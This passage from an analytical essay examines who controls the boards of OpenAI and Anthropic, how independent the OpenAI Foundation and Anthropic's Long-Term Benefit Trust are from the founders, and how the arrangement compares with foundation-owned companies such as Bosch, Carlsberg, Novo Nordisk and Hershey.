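
But selling its shares could make the Foundation better at protecting the mission. If the directors delay a profitable model because it might be dangerous, a Foundation with a large stake loses money. Its directors may tell themselves that the lost money would have cured diseases. The warrant adds to this pressure, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards speed when the public might be better off with caution. Because of this pressure, investors may want the Foundation to keep its shares, while people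 worried about AI safety might want it to sell them.

A sale would also weaken the Foundation's protection against shareholders. Without ordinary shares, it could not vote against a director's removal, and the proportion of other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director would fall from 90% to 67%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements, but directors who expected shareholders to remove them might pay more attention to the share price. Bracy and Aguilar are right that the Foundation could keep control after selling its stake, although that control would be somewhat less secure.

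### What the founders hold

Altman's formal power over appointments comes from one seat on the Foundation's board. When OpenAI described the new structure, he was one of eight directors and the only founder. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September. If nobody has left, Altman has one vote out of 11. He also sits on OpenAI Group's board, but the Foundation can remove him.

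Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Sam Altman took no equity in OpenAI Group when it was formed. If that is still true, he has no shareholder votes. Unlike Zuckerberg, he can influence the choice of directors only by persuading the other members of the Foundation's board.

SAN estimates that Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a stake of about $30 billion, which is 3.5% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion. The stake may help him influence a vote to remove a director, but it doesn't let him elect one. Zaremba runs the Foundation's AI resilience program but is not a Foundation director. OpenAI has not published the holdings of all its founders, so their combined economic stake is unclear.

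On paper, OpenAI's founders do not control the Foundation, the Foundation chooses more than a majority of OpenAI Group's directors, and the founders cannot take this power back alone. But it is doubtful that they ever had control to give up. No founder owned the nonprofit in 2015, and none could dominate the others in 2017. By 2025 control belonged to a charity that two state governments were watching closely.

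### The planned stock market listing

A stock market listing could change the founders' votes. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told employees in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if business went well. In September Altman said OpenAI would not rush, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. In early November Brockman said he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

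OpenAI does not seem to have published its prospectus yet, and there seems to be no public sign that it plans supervoting shares for its founders. That is weak evidence about what the final documents will contain, because Anthropic's founders also had no extra votes until the company was preparing to list.

OpenAI's founders would need the Foundation's written approval for new shares that vote for directors. The published list of actions that need approval does not clearly cover shares with extra votes only on other matters. OpenAI could perhaps give founders a share with extra votes on mergers without changing the Class N stock, but the Foundation could still veto a merger and replace any directors who supported the new share.

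Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Under the present terms, selling ordinary shares to the public would not end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Bankers or large investors might still ask OpenAI to weaken that right before they buy, and the Foundation's board would then have to decide whether to agree.

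### Compared with Anthropic

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Shareholders' power over those directors | Two-thirds can remove up to a third of the board in a year | No other shareholder votes on these seats |
| Economic stake | 26% when the recapitalization closed | None |
| Power over a model's release | A committee can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |
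| Founders' special votes | None known | 50.1% of the general vote |

The Foundation has more power over appointments than Anthropic's trust does. At Anthropic, the founders' votes can fill three seats, and those three directors need only one of the trust's four to form a majority. OpenAI's founders can't elect any directors with their shares, and a chief executive who wanted a majority on OpenAI Group's board would have to win over directors the Foundation chose and can replace.

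## Whether the appointing bodies are independent of the founders

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors whom the founders would not have picked. Whether they would do so depends on who runs these bodies and what those people owe the founders.

### Two kinds of independence

Suppose a founder asks five old friends to become trustees of a body that elects most of a company's directors. None of them owns shares, and the company pays each of them the same modest fee whatever it is worth. This makes them independent of the company's money, but not of the founder who chose them. If the founder can also replace them every year and decides which documents they see, they will probably elect whomever the founder suggests.

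BlackRock, by contrast, has a large financial interest in Meta, but Zuckerberg did not choose it as a shareholder and can't remove it.

An appointing body's financial independence depends on whether its members own shares or options, whether their pay rises with the company's value, and whether they can expect a well-paid job at the company later. Its independence from the founders depends on who chose the members, who can remove them and who supplies their information. Trustees who hear about a dangerous model only from the people who built it may not realize there is anything to object to.

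Having no money at stake can make members of an appointing body more likely to defer to a founder. Unlike shareholders, they don't lose money when the founder makes a mistake, so they need some other reason to complain, such as their own view of the company's mission or concern for their reputations.

### How Anthropic chooses trustees

Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors, according to its announcement that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them (Anthropic, 2026). *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 description of the arrangement, gives no figure for their pay. A fixed fee would be compatible with financial independence, but a large one could make a trustee reluctant to risk losing her seat.

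The trustees' independence from the founders is harder to establish. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviews. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing them could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both could easily be true, since founders who care about a mission will look for people who share their understanding of it.

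Some of the first trustees also came from the founders' wider social circle. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described Anthropic's leaders as close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It linked at least two trustees, Christiano and Robinson, to the same movement, though neither is still a trustee.

The trustees now elect their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, as Morley and colleagues explain. This gives the founders an early chance to argue against a candidate, but not a veto. Founders may also meet candidates. According to Anthropic, when Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, became a trustee, he said that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had shown him that the company took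 AI's implications seriously.

Each term lasts one year, so that the trustees regularly reassess one another. Because her colleagues decide whether she stays, a trustee is protected from the founders, but less so from those colleagues. If she alone wants to confront the founders, the others can wait a few months and decline to renew her term. A judge with a long fixed term can hold out with less risk of losing her seat.

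### What the trustees know

Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose burden would clearly far outweigh its benefit.

These are broad rights, but the trustees have to know what to ask for. They have other jobs, while the founders work at the company every day. A trustee who suspects that a safety test went badly can ask for the results, but she may never hear about a test that researchers decided not to run. The directors the trust elected can help, because they see board papers and can question managers in person.

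Morley, Berger and Simmerman were Anthropic's lawyers when they designed the trust, and Berger and Simmerman's firm, Wilson Sonsini, also appears as counsel on the cover of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is not improper for a law firm to serve the same client twice, but in a serious dispute with the founders, the trustees would want their own lawyers and might have to ask Anthropic to pay for them.

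The founders' company can also enforce the trust agreement against the trustees. It can sue them if they exceed their powers, but it has little reason to complain if they never use those powers. No beneficiary can sue the trustees for being too cautious, because the trust exists for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries.

### Turnover, and one trustee's move to the company

Only Shah, the chair, remains from the original five trustees. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined. Bernanke joined in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs were then the only trustees, with one seat empty.

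The trust seems to have had three members between January and July 2026: Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. During those months it elected the director who gave its appointees a majority on Anthropic's board. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have made that choice. A small group can work well, but each member's relationship with the founders matters more than it would in a larger one.

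Cuéllar left the trust in August, after about seven months as a trustee, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. When he joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said he would return to Stanford University that summer to run a research center and a scholarship program.

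There were good reasons to hire Cuéllar. He had served in three presidential administrations and co-led a study that informed a California law, supported by Anthropic, on AI developers' safety reporting and whistleblowers. Nothing public suggests that he was lenient with the founders as a trustee, and he gave up his seat when he took the job.

His example may lead other trustees to hope for a senior position at Anthropic, even if they own no shares. A founder decides whom to hire for such a position, so these trustees have a reason to avoid making enemies of the founders, which weakens both kinds of independence. A rule that trustees can't work for Anthropic for two years after leaving would remove much of this incentive. It would also put off some well-qualified people, but probably not many with careers as distinguished as Bernanke's.

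### The directors the trust has elected

The trust has elected four directors, counting Chris Liddell. When he joined, Anthropic did not say who had elected him, but *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), concludes by elimination that it must have been the trust.

| Director | Joined the board | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | About 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
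| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | By January 2026 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official | By April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

The trust's directors had been a majority of the board for only a month or so when Kreps resigned, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. His resignation left three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. For about five months, the trust could elect a majority of the board but its directors were not a majority, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote on most questions.

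Amodei could not have used that vote where he had a conflict of interest, which presumably includes a vote on his own dismissal. Even without that vote, though, three votes out of six would not have been a majority for dismissing him. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, as loops urged. Good directors take time to find, so the delay may mean little, but trustees who expected a confrontation with the founders would probably have filled the seat sooner.

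There seems to be no public record of the trust opposing the founders, either by removing a director or by electing someone they didn't want. The record is limited, because the trust's directors were not a majority of the board before April 2026 and the trustees give their advice in private. The founders also have some influence over how the trust's directors work through Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, as Financial Express reported. A chair normally has a large say in what the directors discuss.

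### The OpenAI Foundation's overlapping boards

None of Anthropic's founders is a trustee. Altman sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he can take part when it discusses who should oversee him, unless its conflict-of-interest rules exclude him.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the business they are supposed to oversee. At least two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. If they are the only exceptions, and nobody has left since the latest appointments, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are on both boards, the most that the attorneys general's conditions allow.

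The Foundation has 11 directors, so it needs six votes to replace somebody on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano would therefore have to persuade at least four directors who also sit on that board. Those four might have approved the disputed decision together with the colleague they were being asked to remove.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on the taxation of nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Her concern applies even to directors who own no shares, since people who spend their time planning a company's growth tend to want it to grow. But directors on both boards also know much more about the business than an outsider could. Anthropic's trustees often have to request information that most of the Foundation's directors would already have.

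Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. He can therefore judge a release without having helped set the company's commercial plans. Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, so he receives much of the information that the directors receive without being responsible for the business. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees.

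### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors demanded his return, and he was reinstated within five days.

Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety, although people still disagree about exactly what happened. This is the only known case in which such a board has used its power against a founder.

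### Legal power and effective power

A board has legal power over a decision if a court would uphold it, and effective power if the decision lasts. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had legal power over Altman's job but not effective power. Microsoft, which had no vote on who ran OpenAI, helped to reverse their decision to fire him.

One failure doesn't prove that every such board will fail. The OpenAI directors gave the public only a brief explanation, and a board with detailed evidence, a respected successor and some advance support from investors might have won. Employees may also be less willing to defend a popular chief executive who has hidden a dangerous test result than one who is vaguely accused of dishonesty.

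Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors they elect to remove the chief executive. In December 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, even after it had elected three of the five directors then planned. That is correct about the trustees, but it leaves out what their directors could do. In the same article Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening there.

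The extra step could make a dismissal more stable. If trustees and experienced directors such as Hastings both conclude that a founder has to go, investors may take the decision more seriously than the view of a few outsiders. But the extra step also gives more people a chance to back down. Directors whom the trust elected might decide that the trustees are wrong, and the trustees would then have to replace them in public while the founders used the delay to gather support.

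Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." OpenAI's experience suggests that character isn't enough, since a brave and well-informed trustee may still lose if nobody credible is immediately available to run the company.

### The argument that Anthropic's trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique published on AI Lab Watch, questioned whether the trust had even legal power. It noted that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and that Anthropic had not said how large this majority had to be. If a few big investors, perhaps Google and Amazon, held most of the stock, they might easily reach it.

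Even if stockholders never used their power to abolish the trust, trustees who knew about it might avoid doing anything that investors disliked. AI Lab Watch also argued that publishing the percentages would do Anthropic almost no harm unless they made the trust look weak, so it treated the company's silence as evidence that they did. It asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or at least let an auditor read it and report on it.

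AI Lab Watch objected mainly to the secrecy. It accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trustees did something illegitimate.

Later disclosures have settled some of its questions:

| Question in 2024 | Answer by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has the trust elected any directors? | Yes, four |
| Who are the trustees and directors? | Their names are public |
| Could Google and Amazon outvote the trust's supporters? | They have no general vote |
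| Who can overrule the trustees? | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus |
| What is in the trust agreement? | Still secret in early October 2026 |

Whether the trustees can be overruled is the most important question and has the least certain answer. In the charter as it stood before the listing, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other holders. Loops concluded that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. Another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might limit whom the trust can elect. Loops urged Anthropic to publish both immediately instead of waiting for the listing.

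If thezvi is right about the prospectus, the founders would have a part in removing a body meant to be able to overrule them. The 2024 critique would then have been right that others could overrule the trustees, but wrong about who could do so. The prospectus also provides for the possibility that the special stock ends up with someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, and Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

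AI Lab Watch's inference from Anthropic's secrecy was reasonable at the time but now looks too strong. Private companies often keep agreements among their owners confidential, and the charter turned out to protect the trust better than a reader in 2024 might have feared. But most private companies don't ask the public to rely on those agreements as a safeguard, so Anthropic has less excuse for keeping its own confidential.

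A commenter on the critique distinguished bodies that are ineffective by design from those that are ineffective in practice. The new documents mostly concern design. Another commenter thought that few governance arrangements work well in extreme cases, and that outsiders should assume they are mediocre until they see good evidence otherwise.

### Whether unused power changes anything

Defenders of the trust can reply that a power may have an effect even if nobody uses it. A chief executive who knows that the board can dismiss him may drop a reckless plan before the directors hear of it. The trust's defenders would then have no victories to cite, because the trust had already worked. AI Lab Watch used the same reasoning when it argued that stockholders' unused powers could make the trustees timid, so a critic who accepts that argument can't dismiss the reply.

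The absence of conflict between the trustees and the founders has several possible explanations. The trustees may agree with the founders, defer to them, know too little to object, or have won arguments in private. Praise from departing trustees does little to show which explanation is right. When Bahl and Robinson left the trust, both praised Anthropic's leaders, but they did so in the company's own announcement.

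Better evidence of independence would be a decision that the founders changed after learning that the trustees, or the directors the trustees had chosen, would object. Emails or board minutes could show this, especially if they recorded the founders' original plan. A case in which the trustees rejected a board candidate proposed by the founders would also be better evidence. A decision that favored safety would prove little by itself, because Anthropic's founders say they care about safety and might have made the same decision without a trust.

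One could also compare how the company behaved before and after April 2026, when the trust's directors first became a majority, and again after Kreps left. If the founders took more risks whenever the trust was weaker, that would suggest its power had been restraining them. The comparison would be rough, since Anthropic was also growing very quickly and preparing to sell shares that year.

Some more direct evidence comes from OpenAI, where Kolter testified that his committee had asked for delays. This shows that the committee was active, though it was making requests to the company, not trying to remove a founder. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's trustees have not testified about anything similar.

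## How rare the arrangement is

Two of the leading AI developers let a disinterested body choose most of their directors. Hardly any other technology company does this, but Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses. How rare the arrangement looks therefore depends on which companies are included in the comparison.

### AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are two of nine well-known AI developers. A third is Meta, where Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the board. The table covers the other six.

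| Developer | Who elects the directors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Documented in SpaceX's prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | Google, whose parent company Page and Brin control | Documented |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Its founder, Mira Murati, who votes her co-founders' shares | Reported only |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | None public |
| Mistral | Its founders and investors, in unknown proportions | One investor's seat documented, the rest unknown |
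| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Reported from Chinese company records |

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, but it dropped that status the next year. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June, raising $75 billion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Before the listing, Musk had 85.1% of the votes through his 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to investingLive's (2026) report on the prospectus. Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he had just over 82% of the votes at the listing.

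These percentages also imply how much of SpaceX Musk owned. If there are *A* Class A shares and *B* Class B shares, then

(0.123*A* + 9.36*B*) / (*A* + 10*B*) = 0.851

so *B* is about 0.86*A*, and Musk had about half of all the shares. Some of these may be shares he hasn't earned yet. Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing* describes an award of a billion Class B shares that depends partly on SpaceX establishing a Martian colony of at least a million people. Still, Musk's stake is much larger than those of most founders with extra votes. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, an owner of half the company would accept a loss to it of up to $2 for each dollar of personal benefit, compared with about $70 for one of Anthropic's founders.

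SpaceX also gives Musk a job protection that Google and Meta do not give their founders. Fortune (2026) reports that only the Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, citing a letter from fund overseers who objected that he could lose these positions only by voting against himself. At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder then replaces the board, but SpaceX's directors apparently cannot dismiss Musk.

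Google DeepMind's founders wanted an arrangement a little like Anthropic's but failed to get it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and then spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with another of its research groups, and Hassabis now runs the combined lab.

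By the time of those talks, DeepMind's founders had no control to give up. They were asking Google to give up control over research it was paying for, and Google had little reason to agree. Anthropic's founders wrote the first version of their trust into the company's documents in 2021, when they still had much more bargaining power.

Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports that year, the founders' shares carry 100 votes each, and Murati casts her co-founders' votes as well as her own. She also reportedly has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined, so she would be able to win every vote there even if investors chose all the other directors.

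Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company has not disclosed who elects its board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the term "mission guardians" for people who appoint their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Citing that paper, Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave mission guardians power over their new companies.

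Mistral, the French developer, has a legal form that lets its owners arrange its management almost however they like. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, bought about 11% of it in September 2025 and got a seat on its strategic committee. How the other votes are divided is not public. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that Liang co-founded. According to reports from early 2025 based on company records, he held about 84% of DeepSeek through other companies, which would normally be enough to choose its directors.

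Two of nine is a high proportion, but the two cases are closely related. Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's nonprofit board before they designed their own arrangement. Former leaders of OpenAI started four companies, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and only Anthropic is known to have adopted such an arrangement.

### Technology companies

No public register records who elects the directors of every technology company. The search for other cases drew on Fried and Reiter's paper, research on foundation-owned companies, and press and company accounts of technology businesses that nonprofits control, but did not include reading every company's charter. Ritter counts 3,365 technology companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2025, of which 324 had more than one class of shares. One of those 324 charters might contain a special share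 like the one Anthropic's trust holds, though somebody would probably have noticed one at a well-known company.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the most familiar candidate, but no founder gave up control of a valuable company to create its arrangement. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, owns all of Mozilla Corporation and so chooses its directors. Netscape released its browser's code to the public in 1998, and volunteers and employees developed it together. AOL, which had bought Netscape, was closing its browser business in 2003 when it helped set up the foundation with $2 million. The foundation created the corporation in 2005.

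AOL handed over the Mozilla project, which it no longer wanted to run. Mitchell Baker, who had led the project since 1999, chaired the foundation for many years and also served as the corporation's chief executive. Mozilla is more like OpenAI in its early years than like Anthropic, because the nonprofit came before the business. The corporation also has no outside investors for the foundation to overrule.

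Proton, a Swiss encrypted email company, is a closer match. In 2024 Andy Yen, one of its founders, and two other early members gave shares to a new Proton Foundation. The foundation became the main shareholder, and nobody can take over the company without its consent. But Yen stayed on as chief executive and joined the foundation's board, along with a colleague and three outsiders, including Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Proton has not made clear whether the foundation alone can elect most of the company's directors.

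Yen and the other two donors presumably controlled Proton before the donation, because their shares were enough to make the foundation its main shareholder. Yen and his colleague hold two of the five seats on the foundation's board, so they need only one of the three outsiders to agree with them to have a majority. Proton is small compared with Google or Anthropic, and no public investors were waiting to buy its shares. Its example shows that a technology founder can give control to a foundation, but it is weak evidence that many would.

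The search found no other large technology company whose founders let a body like Anthropic's trust choose most directors. If none of the companies in Ritter's total had such an arrangement, adding Anthropic would make it one listing in 3,366, or about 0.03%. That percentage is weak evidence of how often founders consider the idea, because most founders did not control their companies when the companies listed.

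### Precedents in other industries

Fried and Reiter looked at companies of any kind and found only three where mission guardians could overrule investors and the mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start. The three were OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter left out companies such as Bosch and Patagonia because these have no outside investors to overrule, and companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controlling bodies need the business to make money.

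The count depends heavily on these definitions. Counting every company whose founder gave an outside body the choice of directors would add many more, including some over a century old. The following precedents involve different mechanisms.

| Company | Who gave up control, and when | What the founder or family kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, ice cream | Its founders and other shareholders sold it to Unilever in 2000 | No control of the company |
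| Reuters, news agency | The newspapers that owned it, in 1941 and 1984 | The founder's family had already left |
| Bosch, engineering | Robert Bosch's heirs, in 1964 | About 7% of the votes |
| Carlsberg, brewing | J.C. Jacobsen, at his death in 1887 | No lasting power to choose the foundation's board |
| Novo Nordisk, medicines | Founders of its two predecessors, from the 1920s to the 1950s | No special votes today |
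| Hershey, chocolate | Milton Hershey, in 1918 | He continued to lead the company |
| The Guardian, newspaper | John Russell Scott, in 1936 | He chaired the trust, and relatives later held senior posts |
| Patagonia, clothing | Yvon Chouinard and his family, in 2022 | They guide the trust and choose its leaders |

#### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield controlled Ben & Jerry's through dual-class shares after it sold shares to the public in 1984. They later agreed to its sale to Unilever, a much larger company, which accepted a separate Ben & Jerry's board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission and brand, but Unilever got most of the control, including over operations and finance.

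Unilever and the independent directors settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold Unilever securities in response. Unilever also lost billions of dollars in market value, though the share price alone isn't enough to tell how much of the loss came from the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

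Fried and Reiter draw a parallel with Altman's dismissal in 2023, which also backfired on the directors. They predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Their sample is very small, and only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose the arrangement for a business that already had investors. But the Ben & Jerry's case matters for Anthropic because the trouble came after two quiet decades, when the original directors' successors disagreed with the owner about a subject nobody had expected.

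#### Reuters and Bosch

The newspapers that owned Reuters created a trust in 1941 to protect its independence during the war. When Reuters went public in 1984, it issued a single "Founders Share" to the new Reuters Founders Share Company, whose directors act as trustees. If somebody tried to take over Reuters or weaken the share's protections, this share could outvote all the others combined. Shareholders still chose Reuters's directors in ordinary elections.

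The Founders Share Company thus had a veto but could not appoint a board. In 2008, after the Thomson family's company agreed to support principles of independence and freedom from bias, the trustees allowed it to take control of the merged Thomson Reuters. Anthropic's trust has more power over who sits on the board but less over takeovers, because it has to rely on the directors it elects to stop a sale.

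Bosch separates ownership from votes almost completely. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94% of the company but has no votes. A separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost none of the equity. Under German law, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The chair, who can break a tie, normally comes from the shareholders' side.

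The partners in the voting body choose new partners, so the Bosch family can't simply reclaim control. But current and former Bosch executives have often been partners, so a body without an economic stake may still share the managers' opinions, much as Anthropic's trustees might share the founders'. Bosch's parent company has never listed on a stock exchange, and the charity that owns most of it cannot vote out the partners.

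#### Foundations with control of listed companies

Jacobsen, Carlsberg's founder, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery in his will. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's five board members from among its own members. The foundation still has about three quarters of the votes in Carlsberg, a listed company, with less than a third of the capital. This is one of the clearest cases of a founder giving power to people whom neither he nor his heirs could choose. But Jacobsen ran the brewery until he died, so the people he empowered could not dismiss him from it.

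Ernst Abbe gave up more during his lifetime. He was a physicist and co-owner of Carl Zeiss, a German optics company at the forefront of the technology of its time. Abbe set up a foundation in 1889 and transferred his stake to it two years later. A state ministry administered the foundation under rules he had helped write. Abbe remained one of the company's managers until 1903. He had not founded Zeiss, though much of its success came from his designs.

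Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, came from the 1989 merger of two Danish insulin producers. Each producer already had its own foundation, and the foundations merged too. The Novo Nordisk Foundation now has about 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital. Employees elect some of the directors, and the foundation can choose the rest.

The foundation used this power in 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to the American drugmaker Eli Lilly. The foundation wanted to replace more directors, and sooner, than the board did. The company's chair and six other directors left, and in November the foundation elected its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to lead the company's board as well.

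This shows that a foundation can replace most of a very large listed company's independent directors without employees or investors reversing the decision. But the dispute was about how to restore the company's commercial success, which most investors also wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that three of the foundation's four purposes depend on receiving money from Novo Nordisk far into the future. Trying to stop the company from selling a profitable medicine would be a harder test of the foundation's power.

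Hershey has a similar arrangement in the United States. Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune to a trust for a school for orphans, and the trust now has about 80% of the votes in the listed chocolate company. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would depend less on one investment. They had enough votes to approve a sale, but Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to stop them, partly because a sale might harm the town of Hershey.

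#### Trusts that keep an owner's principles, or an owner's influence

John Russell Scott gave the ordinary shares in the Manchester Guardian's company to a trust after his father and brother died within months of each other in 1932. Another death could have produced a tax bill large enough to force a sale. The trust also protected the newspaper's editorial independence. Scott became the trust's first chair, so the arrangement restricted his heirs more than it restricted him.

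In 1966 Laurence Scott, who chaired the newspaper's company, pursued a merger with The Times. His cousin Richard, who chaired the Scott Trust, opposed it, and the merger did not happen. Members of the same family could therefore disagree when they had different responsibilities, but this doesn't prove that the trust would have been as firm if both men had wanted the merger. The trust's successor owns the whole group, so it has no outside shareholders to satisfy.

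Chouinard and his family divided Patagonia's shares between two bodies in 2022. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the company, and the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights environmental damage, received the other 98%. The trust can choose every director, but the family and its advisers oversee the trust, so Chouinard gave up much less of his influence than of his wealth.

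Holders of a special class of New York Times Company shares elect about 70% of its directors, and holders of its publicly traded shares elect the rest. A trust for the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds nearly all the special shares, which make up only about half a percent of the company. Lichtenberg compares this structure with Anthropic's, and the two divide the board in similar ways. But the Times trustees belong to the family that benefits from the trust, and A.G. Sulzberger is both chairman and publisher. The trust keeps control in the family across generations rather than giving it up.

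### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundation ownership is common in Northern Europe, particularly in Denmark. Denmark has about a thousand foundations that own businesses, and most of them control small or medium-sized companies. Foundation-owned companies make up roughly 5–10% of the Danish economy, depending on the measure. Their share of the stock market's value is much larger, well over half in some years, mainly because of Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk.

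These foundations serve different purposes. Thomsen also names Ikea, Rolex and India's Tata Group as foundation-owned, and says that such foundations typically combine business with philanthropy but put the business first. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, he explains that heirs can't inherit a foundation's holding or divide it among themselves. But some foundations exist to benefit the founder's descendants, so a family can permanently give up the shares and still receive money from the foundation.

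In standard economic theory, foundation ownership should work badly. No individual owner gets richer when the company does well, and the foundation's board chooses its own successors and is safe from a takeover. A foundation that insists on keeping a minimum percentage of the votes may also struggle to raise money by selling shares. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) find it striking that self-appointing boards have nevertheless completely controlled many successful companies for a long time.

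Thomsen and his co-authors found that foundation-owned companies keep the same owner for longer, replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Foundation-owned companies also scored higher on a measure of how far ahead companies plan their investment, finance and employment. The researchers think foundations cause at least part of this long-term behavior.

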